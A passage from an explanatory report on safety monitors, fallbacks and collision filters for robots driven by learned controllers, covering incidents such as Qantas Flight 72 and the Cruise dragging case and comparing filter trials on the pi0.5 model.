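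Slower checks can also leave the monitor relying on outdated information. A vision-language model that classifies the object beside the arm as a box or somebody's hand may produce a result only about once a second. If each result takes half a second to compute, the monitor may be acting on a picture that is 1.5 seconds old. A hand moving at 2 m/s can travel three metres in that time, so a result of "box" may have been correct when the camera took the picture but wrong by the time the monitor acts on it.

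One remedy is to make the margin depend on how recently the object was classified. Just after a confident classification of "box", the arm may pass close by. The margin then grows gradually towards a cautious value, and shrinks again when a new classification confirms the box.

An unreviewed trial from August 2026 compared this rule with two simpler ones on a small arm carrying an object past a box. When the arm always treated the box as a person, it never moved while the box was there. When it used the latest verdict, however old, it delivered the object in all six runs, but in one of them the tool entered the area where the camera had located the box. When it used this rule, with its ageing margin, the tool stayed out of that area in all three runs and the arm delivered the object in two.

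This is weak evidence for the rule, because there were very few runs and only the ageing version had an extra fixed margin. The one incursion also began when the camera briefly lost track of the box, which had little to do with the age of a verdict. In a simulation, the ageing rule was significantly safer than trusting the latest verdict when neither rule had the extra margin, but the difference disappeared when both had it. The simulation also simplified the tool to a point and the obstacle to a disc. The physical system measured a verdict's age from when the answer arrived instead of when the camera took the picture, so every verdict was older than the monitor assumed. This mistake is easy to make, and it shrinks the margin when it should be growing.

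### When one fault blinds both

Suppose low sun through a loading door dazzles a robot's only camera. The learned controller no longer detects the worker ahead and speeds up, and the monitor, which uses the same camera, doesn't detect the danger either. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is worse than two separate faults because the controller is most likely to issue a dangerous command when the monitor can't detect it.

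A rough calculation shows how much common causes matter even in ordinary hardware. If two safety channels each fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily test finds any failure, both will fail independently within the same day about once in 400 million hours. But if 2% of faults disable both channels at once, for example because they share a power supply, the pair will fail about once in 5 million hours. These shared faults are about eighty times as frequent as independent double failures, and adding a third channel on the same power supply would hardly help.

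The best remedy is a second sensor that works on a different principle. Ultrasound isn't affected by glare, and a company release carried by All About Industries describes Sonair's ultrasonic sensor as a layer that sits beneath any camera or AI software and independently checks the space around the robot. Another option is to use several detection methods in the software. In *Person and Object Detection*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes its system, which uses several cameras and combines detectors for whole objects and body parts with depth and motion analysis. This helps when one method misses a crouching worker, but the system would still fail if steam blocked all the cameras.

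Wall-mounted cameras can also cover areas the robot can't see. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia Is Tackling a Hidden Problem in Humanoid Robots* gives the example of a forklift that uses warehouse cameras to look round a corner before it turns.

### NVIDIA's Halos and Agility's Digit

The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) has built a commercial product around these ideas. Halos for Robotics, announced on 22 June, is a safety system that combines computers, sensor connections, software and an inspection service. The main computer runs the AI models, while a separate section of the chip with its own power, clock and connections handles the safety decisions.

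NVIDIA describes how the version with external cameras works in a loading bay. A forklift's own safety sensors tend to wrongly register trailer walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops inside a trailer. In the Halos design, cameras in the building track people and vehicles. When the forklift is in the trailer and the loading area is empty, the system temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard protection so that it can work at full speed. The protection comes back on as soon as a worker enters the area, or if a separate program detects blocked cameras, failed lights or images unlike the training data. The system also discards reports that arrive too late.

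This addresses several of the problems above, but it creates a new one. Normally, if an external camera misses a worker, the robot is no less safe than it would be without the camera. Here, the same miss leaves the onboard protection switched off with somebody nearby. Safety depends on the learned detection and on the program that checks whether the detection can be trusted. That program may not catch the miss, because an image can look normal when a worker is hidden behind a pallet. Using the cameras only to add restrictions would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't let the forklift move any faster.

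Agility Robotics, whose humanoids were still behind fences in the 2025 tests, is the first company to use Halos. It is adding NVIDIA's safety computer and the basic Halos software to its own system for detecting people around Digit, its warehouse robot. The announcement doesn't say that Digit will use the external cameras, so the forklift example is weak evidence of how Digit will behave.

NVIDIA claims that the loading-bay design gives "higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage" than onboard sensors alone, but it publishes no figures for either. It also cites more than 18,600 engineering years of work on vehicle safety, which measures effort rather than results. The outside evidence is narrower than these claims. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the loading-bay safety concept, and in June it was still inspecting the robot computer and software for their readiness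 for certification. NVIDIA owns the laboratory that helps customers prepare for certification. An independent body has accredited the laboratory, but Agility still had to obtain final certification elsewhere. NVIDIA says the chip's safety section is capable of SIL 3, a stricter level than PL d. That rating concerns faults in the chip and doesn't cover whether a network running on it will recognise a person on a ladder.

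### Qantas Flight 72

A monitor with false data can cause harm as well as miss a danger. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its flight computers abruptly pushed the nose down. The manoeuvre threw most of the people who weren't strapped in against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), lists at least 110 injured passengers and nine injured crew members, twelve of them seriously hurt.

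The computers were acting to prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. They took this angle from three independent units. One had begun to send brief false values marked as valid, but the other two worked normally throughout the flight, and their correct readings should have been enough.

The flaw was in how the software combined the three readings. It normally averaged the first two. If either strayed too far from the median, the computers used the last good figure for 1.2 seconds, and if the discrepancy lasted more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. But after the 1.2 seconds, the software accepted the next average without comparing the readings again. A second false spike arrived at that moment. The faulty unit gave 50.6 degrees and its neighbour gave the true 2.3, so the computers used an angle of about 26 degrees.

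Two protective functions responded at once. From simulations, the investigators attributed 4 degrees of the elevator's movement to the stall protection and 6 degrees to a function that stops the nose from pitching up at high speed. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

Taking the middle of the three readings would have ignored the faulty unit. The designers had good reason to avoid that method, because two of the sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the method would then reject the correct reading from the left. The algorithm they used protected against that shared error but not against a rarer fault, and reviews, simulations and tests during development did not reveal this weakness.

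The ATSB found no other case of this flaw causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft, and judged the rate acceptable under the certification rules for an event of this severity. One event is a poor basis for a rate, but taken at face value, the rate is below the maximum PL d allows. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm. The accident involved conventional software and good sensors that experts had reviewed for years, so a robot's monitor is probably vulnerable to similar flaws. Its designers can at least limit what the monitor does with a bad reading. For example, they can allow it only to brake a wheeled robot, so that a false obstacle delays the robot by a few seconds instead of making it swerve and possibly hit somebody.

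### Protecting the monitor from tampering

A boundary can fail through accidental faults or deliberate interference. People can falsify positioning signals, alter software updates or misuse the network that connects a robot to its cameras and its manufacturer. If the learned controller and the monitor run on the same computer, the controller might also have access to the monitor's settings, and a fault or an intruder in one could disable the other.

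Separate hardware protects against this last problem. If the monitor has its own processor and memory, and the controller can only send it proposed commands, someone who takes over the controller still can't change the limits. The monitor's sensors and the line to the brakes have to be separate from the controller too. NVIDIA's system authenticates the devices that supply its sensor data and encrypts the connection, which matters more when the cameras are on a warehouse wall than inside the robot.

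The manufacturer can protect the limits themselves by attaching a cryptographic signature to each settings file. The monitor then rejects any file whose signature doesn't match. This stops outsiders from quietly enlarging the allowed region unless they obtain the manufacturer's key, but it doesn't stop the manufacturer. DJI, for example, turned its American no-fly zones into warnings through its own legitimate update.

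The builder can go further by fixing a maximum speed or motor current in hardware, so that no update can raise it, and letting the software choose any lower value. Even a fully compromised robot then can't exceed the maximum, although it can still do whatever harm is possible below it. But a fixed limit is hard to correct if it turns out to be wrong, so this approach suits a few generous maximums better than a detailed map.

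None of these measures corrects a false signal. A monitor with perfect hardware and signed settings will still enforce a geofence in the wrong place if its satellite position is wrong. It can compare that position with the distance the robot's wheels have travelled and stop the robot when the two disagree. This check catches large discrepancies better than small ones. Limits based on joint encoder readings are easier to protect because the measurement never leaves the robot.

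### The missing failure rates

There is little dispute about limits on the robot's own joints, speed and force, because factories have measured these quantities reliably for decades. It is still unclear whether a monitor can detect people reliably enough around a robot with a learned controller. Published failure rates from working sites would settle this, but none of the companies selling these systems appears to have released any.

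To be useful, such figures would have to include how often the certified system failed to detect a person in time, how often it stopped when nobody was there, and how many hours people spent within the robot's reach. Without those hours, a robot in an empty warehouse would look very safe. The figures should also separate bright halls from dim ones, and standing workers from those who were crouching or partly hidden, because an average can hide the conditions in which most misses occur. Results from robots with fixed programs would only partly substitute for these figures, because a learned controller may approach people at speeds and angles that a fixed program never uses, and may move the cameras into places where they work badly.

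A thousand robots that each spent 1,000 hours a year near people would provide a million hours of evidence a year. Three years at that rate without a dangerous failure would be enough to support a claim of PL d, though a single failure to detect a worker in that time would not rule out PL d.

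## Whether the robot has a safe action at the boundary

Even if a monitor detects every worker in time, the robot must have a safe action to take. In most virtual cages, the robot stops. This works for an arm bolted to the floor, because the floor supports it and springs clamp its joint brakes shut when the power fails, so it can hold its position for days. The main exception is an arm that has already pinned somebody, since its locked joints keep it pressing on them.

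Other machines have to keep moving or balancing to stay safe. A quadcopter can hover at the edge of a geofence until its battery runs low, and then it has to land on whatever is below. A fixed-wing drone can't hover. At 20 m/s in a 45-degree bank, it turns with a radius of about 41 m, so if it is heading straight for the boundary, it has to start turning at least that far away. A car can stop almost anywhere, but in a fast lane another driver may hit it. A two-legged robot can fall over if it switches off.

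### When a humanoid loses power

If brakes locked all its joints at once, a humanoid standing with both feet flat might stay upright, but one in mid-stride would topple. A humanoid whose joints went limp would collapse. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said in a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Humanoid makers told the newspaper they knew of no one the robots had seriously hurt or killed, but the machines are only starting to enter workplaces.

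The article put the heaviest models near 200 pounds (about 90 kg), but Agility Robotics' new Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If a robot of that size toppled like a rigid pole with evenly spread mass, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. The fall would release about 1,100 J, compared with 25 J for the heavier arm in the earlier collision example.

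Agility Robotics' experience shows that a safety device can make a robot fall. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes adding an external safety controller to Digit, which until then had only a remote emergency stop. If communication with the robot failed, it fell over. Agility then put a safety computer on board and added a "category 1" stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this lets Digit stop gently without falling. It helps when the main software makes a mistake or the radio link drops, but not when the battery dies or a knee motor breaks, because a gentle stop needs both the battery and the motor.

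Even with these additions, Agility kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers. Agility acknowledges in *The Realistic Pathway to Home* that its robots still fall, and considers this acceptable inside a fenced cell. Unlike a virtual cage, the fence gives the robot a safe action in almost any state, because the robot can fall over without landing on anybody.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and designed it to work without barriers. The robot can walk out of a person's way, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it can also stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said that the response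 depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the aim is to avoid abrupt shutdowns that require a restart.

A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but it must finish kneeling before anyone comes close enough to be hit. A robot 1.8 m tall could fall on anyone within about 1.8 m. If kneeling takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, so the robot would have to start when the person was about 5 m away. In a busy aisle, it might spend much of the day kneeling. Agility doesn't appear to have published how long its robot takes to kneel or how often it falls while doing so.

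Neura Robotics' two-legged 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds. Its founder, David Reger, told the *Journal* that if a knee stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This should confine the fall to a small area, but the robot could still hit someone crouching at its feet, and Reger's description is not a test result. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. The weight near the floor lets the robot stop without falling, but it can't climb stairs.

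### A standard for robots that balance

Existing safety standards don't cover these machines well. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home. It also excludes robots whose travel a person controls entirely, and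 dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A second part will deal with setting up the robots for particular jobs.

The project won approval in May 2025. In February, ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reported Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation as saying that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish around May 2028, which she called a fast schedule for a standard. The standard is still a committee draft. In September 2026, TecnoAndroid reported that the committee was reviewing the draft and that ISO's 89 voting member countries had yet to vote.

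Agility plans to give some customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to sell it generally by the end of that year. Humanoids may therefore be working without barriers before the standard for them exists. Agility has contributed to the draft, so it knows what the requirements are likely to be, but customers will have no published standard to check its robot against.

### Recovering before the fall, and falling better

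A walking robot usually stops by taking a step. A simple model treats its body as a single mass at height *h*, moving forward at speed *v*. To come to rest standing over its foot, the robot would have to put that foot down at a distance of

*v*√(*h*/*g*)

ahead of the mass, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a mass 0.9 m above the floor and moving at 0.8 m/s, the distance is 24 cm. But the robot can't move its foot there instantly. If swinging a leg forward takes 0.3 s, the body tips further in the meantime, and the foot has to land about 65 cm ahead of the one the robot is standing on. If the robot can't step that far, or if there is a box in the way, one step won't stop it.

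*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes an experiment in which engineers at Google applied this kind of reasoning to a four-legged robot. One controller learned to walk by trial and error on the real robot. A second, trained to regain stability as quickly as possible, took over when the body dropped too low or tilted too far. The engineers set these limits by working out which foot positions still allowed a recovery, then adjusted them on the real robot. While the recovery controller was running, an approximate model of the robot's motion predicted its future states, and the learning controller regained control only if all of them were safe. The learning controller also lost some of its reward each time it triggered a recovery.

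The robot learned two tasks without falling: walking with less energy, and walking with its left and right feet close together. On the first, use of the recovery controller dropped from 20% to almost nothing. The third task was to balance on two diagonally opposite feet. The robot had practised this in simulation but still fell four times, and use of the recovery controller only dropped from about 82.5% to 67.5%.

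The results are good for a robot that learned on real hardware. When the two-leg balance failed, the recovery controller could put the two lifted feet back on the ground. A humanoid is a harder case because it has only two feet. Yang also acknowledged that the theoretical analysis ignored uncertainty about the robot's surroundings and that the team had tuned parts of the switching rule by hand.

More recent work on humanoids also deals with what happens when recovery fails. *SafeFall* (2025) uses a small neural network to monitor the robot and predict falls. A second network takes over only when the first predicts that a fall is unavoidable, unlike Google's recovery controller, which acted while the robot could still avoid falling. The second network then spreads out the impact and protects fragile parts. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) uses a single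 learned controller to try to prevent falls, soften those that happen, and get the robot up again.

In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot learned to brace itself by forming a triangle with its arms. The researchers studied falls from standing and walking, after pushes or motor failures, and transferred the behaviour to a real robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) added soft padding and trained the robot to turn as it fell so the padded parts landed first. The robot survived repeated falls without structural damage, though the researchers think it will need larger and more varied training data to cope with other situations.

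These methods mainly protect the robot. Padding would also soften a collision with a person, but turning to land on the padding could be the wrong move if a child is standing on that side. A designer could add a penalty for hitting people, but the robot would have to detect where everyone was and choose a direction in the fraction of a second before it landed. The fallback is also no longer the simple, proven controller that Simplex requires. In *SafeFall*, one learned network determines when to intervene and another determines what the robot does.

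### Cars that move when they should stay, or stay when they should move

A driverless car in trouble can stop in its lane or pull over first. Engineers call the state it is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". The right choice depends on what has just happened around the car, and its software may misjudge that.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which did the technical part, found that the car's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and followed its programmed response of getting out of traffic.

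The fallback itself, pulling over, did the harm, though it is often the right thing to do after a minor crash. The car was moving at under 8 miles an hour, well within any speed limit a cage would have set. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated in its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

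Too much caution caused trouble in the same city on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation before proceeding. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

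Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for a single car at a broken traffic light. It worked badly when the same fault affected much of the fleet, because the cars shared a limited number of remote workers and blocked one another. A proof about a single car wouldn't reveal this problem.

### A patient half lifted, a vessel half sealed

Stopping a robot that is lifting someone from a bed into a wheelchair leaves the person in the air. Brakes can hold the weight for a while, but this isn't safe if the person is slipping or struggling to breathe. Lowering them is better if the bed or the chair is underneath, but between the two there is only the floor. The robot could also carry the person back to the bed, but that requires more lifting, possibly with the fault that triggered the stop still present.

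In surgery, the safest way to stop can change from one second to the next. Some instruments close a blood vessel by clamping it between two jaws, heating it until the walls fuse, and then cutting through the seal. If a monitor halts the robot before the vessel has fused, the jaws should stay shut, because opening them could start a bleed and pulling away could tear the vessel. If the blade has already cut through a weak seal, freezing doesn't help, and somebody has to clamp the vessel again. An artery that carries half a litre a minute would lose a litre in two minutes, out of the about five litres in an adult's body.

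At present, a surgeon takes over when a surgical robot can't continue. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, examined 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013. In about 10% of them, the team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, continue without it or reschedule. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because hospitals don't report every problem, but they show that the fallback was a trained team that could finish the operation by other means. A robot that operated by itself would need its own way to finish, or a surgeon standing by.

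### Planning from the fallback backwards

Engineers who favour virtual cages can reply that these cases are design mistakes, not flaws in the method. As in Simplex, the designer can calculate the safe set from what the fallback actually does. The fallback can also be something other than stopping, such as the climb used for the F-16.

The same approach works for a walking robot. Suppose the robot has half a metre of clear floor for its next step. In the example above, the length of the stopping step is proportional to speed, so the robot could stop in one step from about 0.6 m/s but not from 0.8 m/s. A filter could cap its speed at 0.6 m/s until the floor cleared. The lifting robot could wait to start until somebody had pushed the chair against the bed to close the gap.

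This reply is right in principle, but the resulting safe set may be too small for the work. A humanoid whose only trusted fallback is cutting the power can't stand up near people. If it can also sit down reliably, it can stand and walk slowly on level ground, but perhaps not use stairs or carry a heavy box above its head. In Google's two-leg balance task, the recovery controller was still in use most of the time after training, so the task is at the edge of what that fallback allows. If nobody is standing by, the filter might have to stop a surgical robot from making the first cut.

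The calculation also has to account for part failures. A humanoid that can stop safely with two working knees may have no safe action if one fails in mid-step. To guard against this, the designer would have to allow only states from which the robot could reach the floor safely even if any one motor failed. That rules out more movements, possibly including ordinary walking beside people. The designer can restore some of these movements by adding a better fallback, such as a spring that straightens a failed knee, or by keeping people farther away.

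### Counting failures per intervention

Testing is mostly how to judge whether a fallback is good enough, and the most useful result would be the number of falls or injuries per intervention. Few published figures take this form. Claims Journal reports that Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but hours don't measure how often Digit had to protect somebody or how often it fell while trying. Yang gave the number of falls and the share of recovery-controller use, but not the number of separate recoveries.

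Cruise estimated one crash in 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, if a car had to respond to a collision once every 100,000 miles, between one response in 100 and one in 1,000 would risk serious injury.

For humanoids, the danger is greater because the fallback is to sit down when a person approaches, so if the robot falls, someone is close by. If a robot sat down 50 times a day and fell once in 10,000 attempts, it would fall about every 200 days. A warehouse with 100 such robots would have a fall about every two days.

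A maker could test this behind a fence, where falls would hurt nobody. To show with 95% confidence that the robot falls less than once in 10,000 attempts, the maker would need about 30,000 attempts without a fall. A hundred robots each sitting down 50 times a day would complete them in six days. The test would have to include heavy loads, ramps, low batteries, people approaching from behind, and robots with a deliberately disabled motor. Agility Robotics defines safety as a statistical calculation, validated by third parties, of the risk of human injury. An outside laboratory could run these tests and publish the number of falls.

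## What filters do to collisions and task success in trials

Even with accurate sensors and a reliable fallback, a virtual cage is little use if the robot can't do its work inside it. Engineers who trust filters expect small corrections to leave most of the work intact, while researchers who would rather train the controller worry that each correction moves the robot somewhere the controller wasn't steering it. Since December 2025, four research groups have attached collision filters to the same vision-language-action model, π0.5, and counted how often the robot hit something and how often it finished its task.

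### Four filters on one model

All four groups left the model's weights unchanged and put a barrier filter between the model and a robot arm. Such a filter can't block all contact, because the arm has to touch the object it is picking up. The filter needs data on which objects are obstacles and where they are.

*VLSA*, from December 2025, uses a vision-language model once, before the arm moves, to identify the object the arm is most likely to hit. Other software finds that object in the camera images and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it. The filter keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, away from the first. The team tested it on a simulated Franka Panda, a widely used research arm. They took 16 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, and placed everyday objects next to the target or across the arm's path. The resulting benchmark, SafeLIBERO,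 has 32 scenes, each run 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs.

Six months later, *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used π0.5 itself to help identify the obstacles. A few of the model's attention heads, which determine what parts of the input it draws on, concentrate on the object it is about to reach for. The filter reads one of these heads at every step, exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. It also tracks the objects continuously, so the team could add 800 simulated runs in which an obstacle moved. However, this method makes the filter less independent of the controller. If the model reaches for a wine glass instead of the requested cup, the filter may exempt the glass.

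In September 2026, two more groups extended the protection beyond the gripper. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and anything it is holding. Their filter divides the space around the arm into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and computes the barrier function *h* from this map by solving Poisson's equation:

∂²*h*/∂*x*² + ∂²*h*/∂*y*² + ∂²*h*/∂*z*² = *f*, with *h* = 0 on every obstacle's surface

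where *f* is a negative function that the designer chooses. In two dimensions, the solution looks like a rubber sheet with pins holding it down at the obstacles and air pushing it up everywhere else. It is zero at every surface and positive in free space, so nobody has to find a formula by hand for a cluttered table.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) keeps VLSA's method of finding the obstacle but covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. The filter follows a moving obstacle by tracking how points on it shift in the camera image. Agarwal tested it on SafeLIBERO and in a further 3,744 simulated runs under six conditions. The obstacle stood still in one condition and moved at 5 cm/s in the other five.

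The table gives each rate first without the filter and then with it. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages of their results for separate groups of tasks.

| Filter | Obstacles | Runs per method | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | Still | 1,600 | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | – |
| Park and colleagues | Still | 1,600 | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% | 15.8% → 56.8% |
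| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 1,600 | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Agarwal | Still | 1,600 | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% | 15.1% → 51.7% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 800 | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 3,744 | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |

With the filters, task success rose clearly in three of the six comparisons and barely changed in the others, while collisions fell sharply in all six. Even so, between 43% and 50% of runs with a filter failed or involved a collision.

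The table can't be used to rank the filters. The same unfiltered model's success rate with still obstacles ranges from 49.1% to 60.0%, so differences between the test set-ups matter a good deal. Agarwal counted a collision whenever the obstacle moved more than 1 mm, which can happen without the robot touching it. Wilkinson and colleagues left out contacts in which only the simulator's simplified shapes overlapped. They also adjusted the success criteria and ran every controller at 100 commands a second, while the other groups used 20.

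Two of the groups reran VLSA's filter in their own set-ups, which allows a better comparison. Wilkinson and colleagues measured collisions in 27.0% of runs and success in 68.1%, while Agarwal measured 30.8% and 64.9%. These results are close to the original 31.1% and 67.5%, even though both groups were promoting rival filters. The reruns weren't exact copies, since Wilkinson and colleagues told the filter which object was the obstacle and Agarwal used a different model to name it.

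### Why success can rise or fall

A collision didn't end a run in these tests, but it could make the task much harder. *VLSA* describes the unfiltered arm getting stuck against things and knocking over obstacles, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up. The filter prevented much of this, and success in one group of tasks rose from 60.0% to 82.8%.

A filter can also move the arm into positions the model has never learned to work from. To clear an obstacle, VLSA's filter may lift the gripper higher than it usually was in π0.5's training examples. The model may then behave erratically and never get back to its target. With the filter, success on the longest tasks, which involve several steps, fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Park and colleagues' filter also lowered success on the long tasks, from 63.5% to 45.5% when the obstacle moved.

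How much VLSA lowers success on long tasks is uncertain, though. When Wilkinson and colleagues reran those tasks, the robot completed 45.0% with the filter, almost the same as before, but only 39.5% without it, so in that comparison the filter helped.

Their own filter lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0% on the tasks that varied the target object. The model sometimes kept trying to pick up an object that the filter wouldn't let it touch. But the share of these tasks completed without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%.

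Part of the trouble, Agarwal notes, is that π0.5 doesn't observe the filter's corrections within a chunk of actions, so it can't plan a way round the obstacle until the next chunk. Wilkinson and colleagues deal with this by treating the chunk as a path. After a detour, their filter steers the arm back towards the path instead of carrying out the remaining movements from the wrong place.

Gains and losses can cancel out in the overall success rate. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the rate was 60.0% without the filter and 60.3% with it. Without the filter, about 15 runs in 100 completed the task without a collision, 83 involved a collision, and one or two failed without a collision. With the filter, 52 completed the task without a collision, 27 involved a collision, and 21 failed without one. The filter therefore prevented many collisions but added about 20 collision-free failures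 per 100 runs. Such failures matter less in a warehouse, where the robot can usually try again, than in a care home.

### Protecting more than the gripper

A filter that protects only the gripper can let the forearm sweep a glass off the table, or let a bottle in the gripper knock over another one. Agarwal extended the protection from the gripper to the wrist and forearm while keeping everything else the same, which reduced collisions with stationary obstacles from 31.3% to 25.2%. Task success fell from 65.6% to 61.6%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

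Wilkinson and colleagues cover the arm's surface with sample points and apply the barrier condition to each one. The filter enlarges every obstacle on its map enough to cover the gaps between points. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around a box that contains it. Collisions occurred in 23.3% of runs without these extra points and in 8.8% with them. The difference is plausible because half the scenes put an obstacle in the path of the arm as it carries an object.

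However, wider protection didn't increase the share of tasks completed without a collision. In tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, the arm had a third as many collisions with their filter as with VLSA's, but the share of collision-free completions was about the same, at 52.1% with their filter and 54.4% with VLSA's. The additional protection mostly replaced collisions with failures to complete the task. That would be worthwhile if the obstacle were somebody's hand, but perhaps not if it were a box of food.

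Mapping the whole workspace in detail also takes time. Wilkinson and colleagues needed 262 ms for each update when they mapped a cube 2.4 m wide with 1 cm cells. They reduced this to 8.5 ms by using 1 cm cells only around the task and 3 cm cells elsewhere.

The other computing times cover different amounts of work. VLSA's filter takes 0.36 ms per step, but this excludes finding the obstacle, which it does once at the start. On a laptop processor, Agarwal's filter takes 2.2 ms or less in 99% of steps, plus about 3 ms each time it updates the obstacle's position. Park and colleagues' filter takes 49.3 ms, mostly to find and track objects, so it barely fits into the 50 ms between commands. π0.5 itself took between 177 and 343 ms to produce each chunk on Agarwal's laptop, depending on its settings. The filters are therefore fast enough to run beside the model, although a slow computer or more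 cameras could make them too slow.

### The collisions that remained

*VLSA* proves that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid completely encloses it, yet 31.1% of runs involved a collision. The software sometimes picked the wrong object or got its position wrong. To remove stray depth readings, it also discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which can leave the ellipsoid smaller than the object. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the theorem doesn't cover.

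Agarwal measured how much these perception errors matter when an obstacle moves 30 cm during a run. When the filter kept using the obstacle's starting position, 30.3% of runs involved a collision. Tracking the obstacle reduced this to 22.4%, and giving the filter its exact shape and movement reduced it to 18.4%. Better cameras alone would therefore not have prevented most of the collisions that remained with tracking. In six of 624 runs, the model that names the obstacle gave a wrong but plausible name, and the filter protected a different object.

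Some of the other causes may lie in the filter's design. It leaves the elbow and upper arm uncovered and only approximates how the links move. It also lets the model's original command through when no command satisfies all its limits. This keeps the robot working, but the limits stop applying in the hardest situations. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm in that case, which is closer to what a virtual cage requires.

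Even with the most protective of the four filters, 8.8% of runs had collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these to obstacles the cameras missed, held objects slipping in the gripper, and faults in the simulation. The simulator represents objects with simplified shapes that can extend past their visible surfaces. When the arm touches one of these invisible edges, the contact can knock it off course and into the object itself.

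The collisions that remained with the filter on were milder. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the unfiltered arm typically pushed the obstacle about 15 cm. When the filter protected the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, the remaining collisions typically pushed it about 3 cm. That may be enough to tip a full glass but probably wouldn't damage a box.

None of these results comes close to the reliability that factories require around people. If each run took a minute, a collision in 8.8% of runs would mean about five an hour, while the factory standard discussed earlier permits at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because SafeLIBERO puts an obstacle in the robot's way in every run and most of the collisions would hurt nobody. But π0.5 also behaves unsafely in ordinary scenes. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested it on the original LIBERO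 tasks, where it succeeded in 96.6% of runs but met the benchmark's safety criteria in only 77.6%, so it completed the task unsafely in at least 19% of runs.

### Training with the filter in place

All four groups added their filter to an already trained model. A developer could instead train the controller with the filter running, so that it learns to work within the limits, but the filter might interfere with learning and leave the controller worse at its task.

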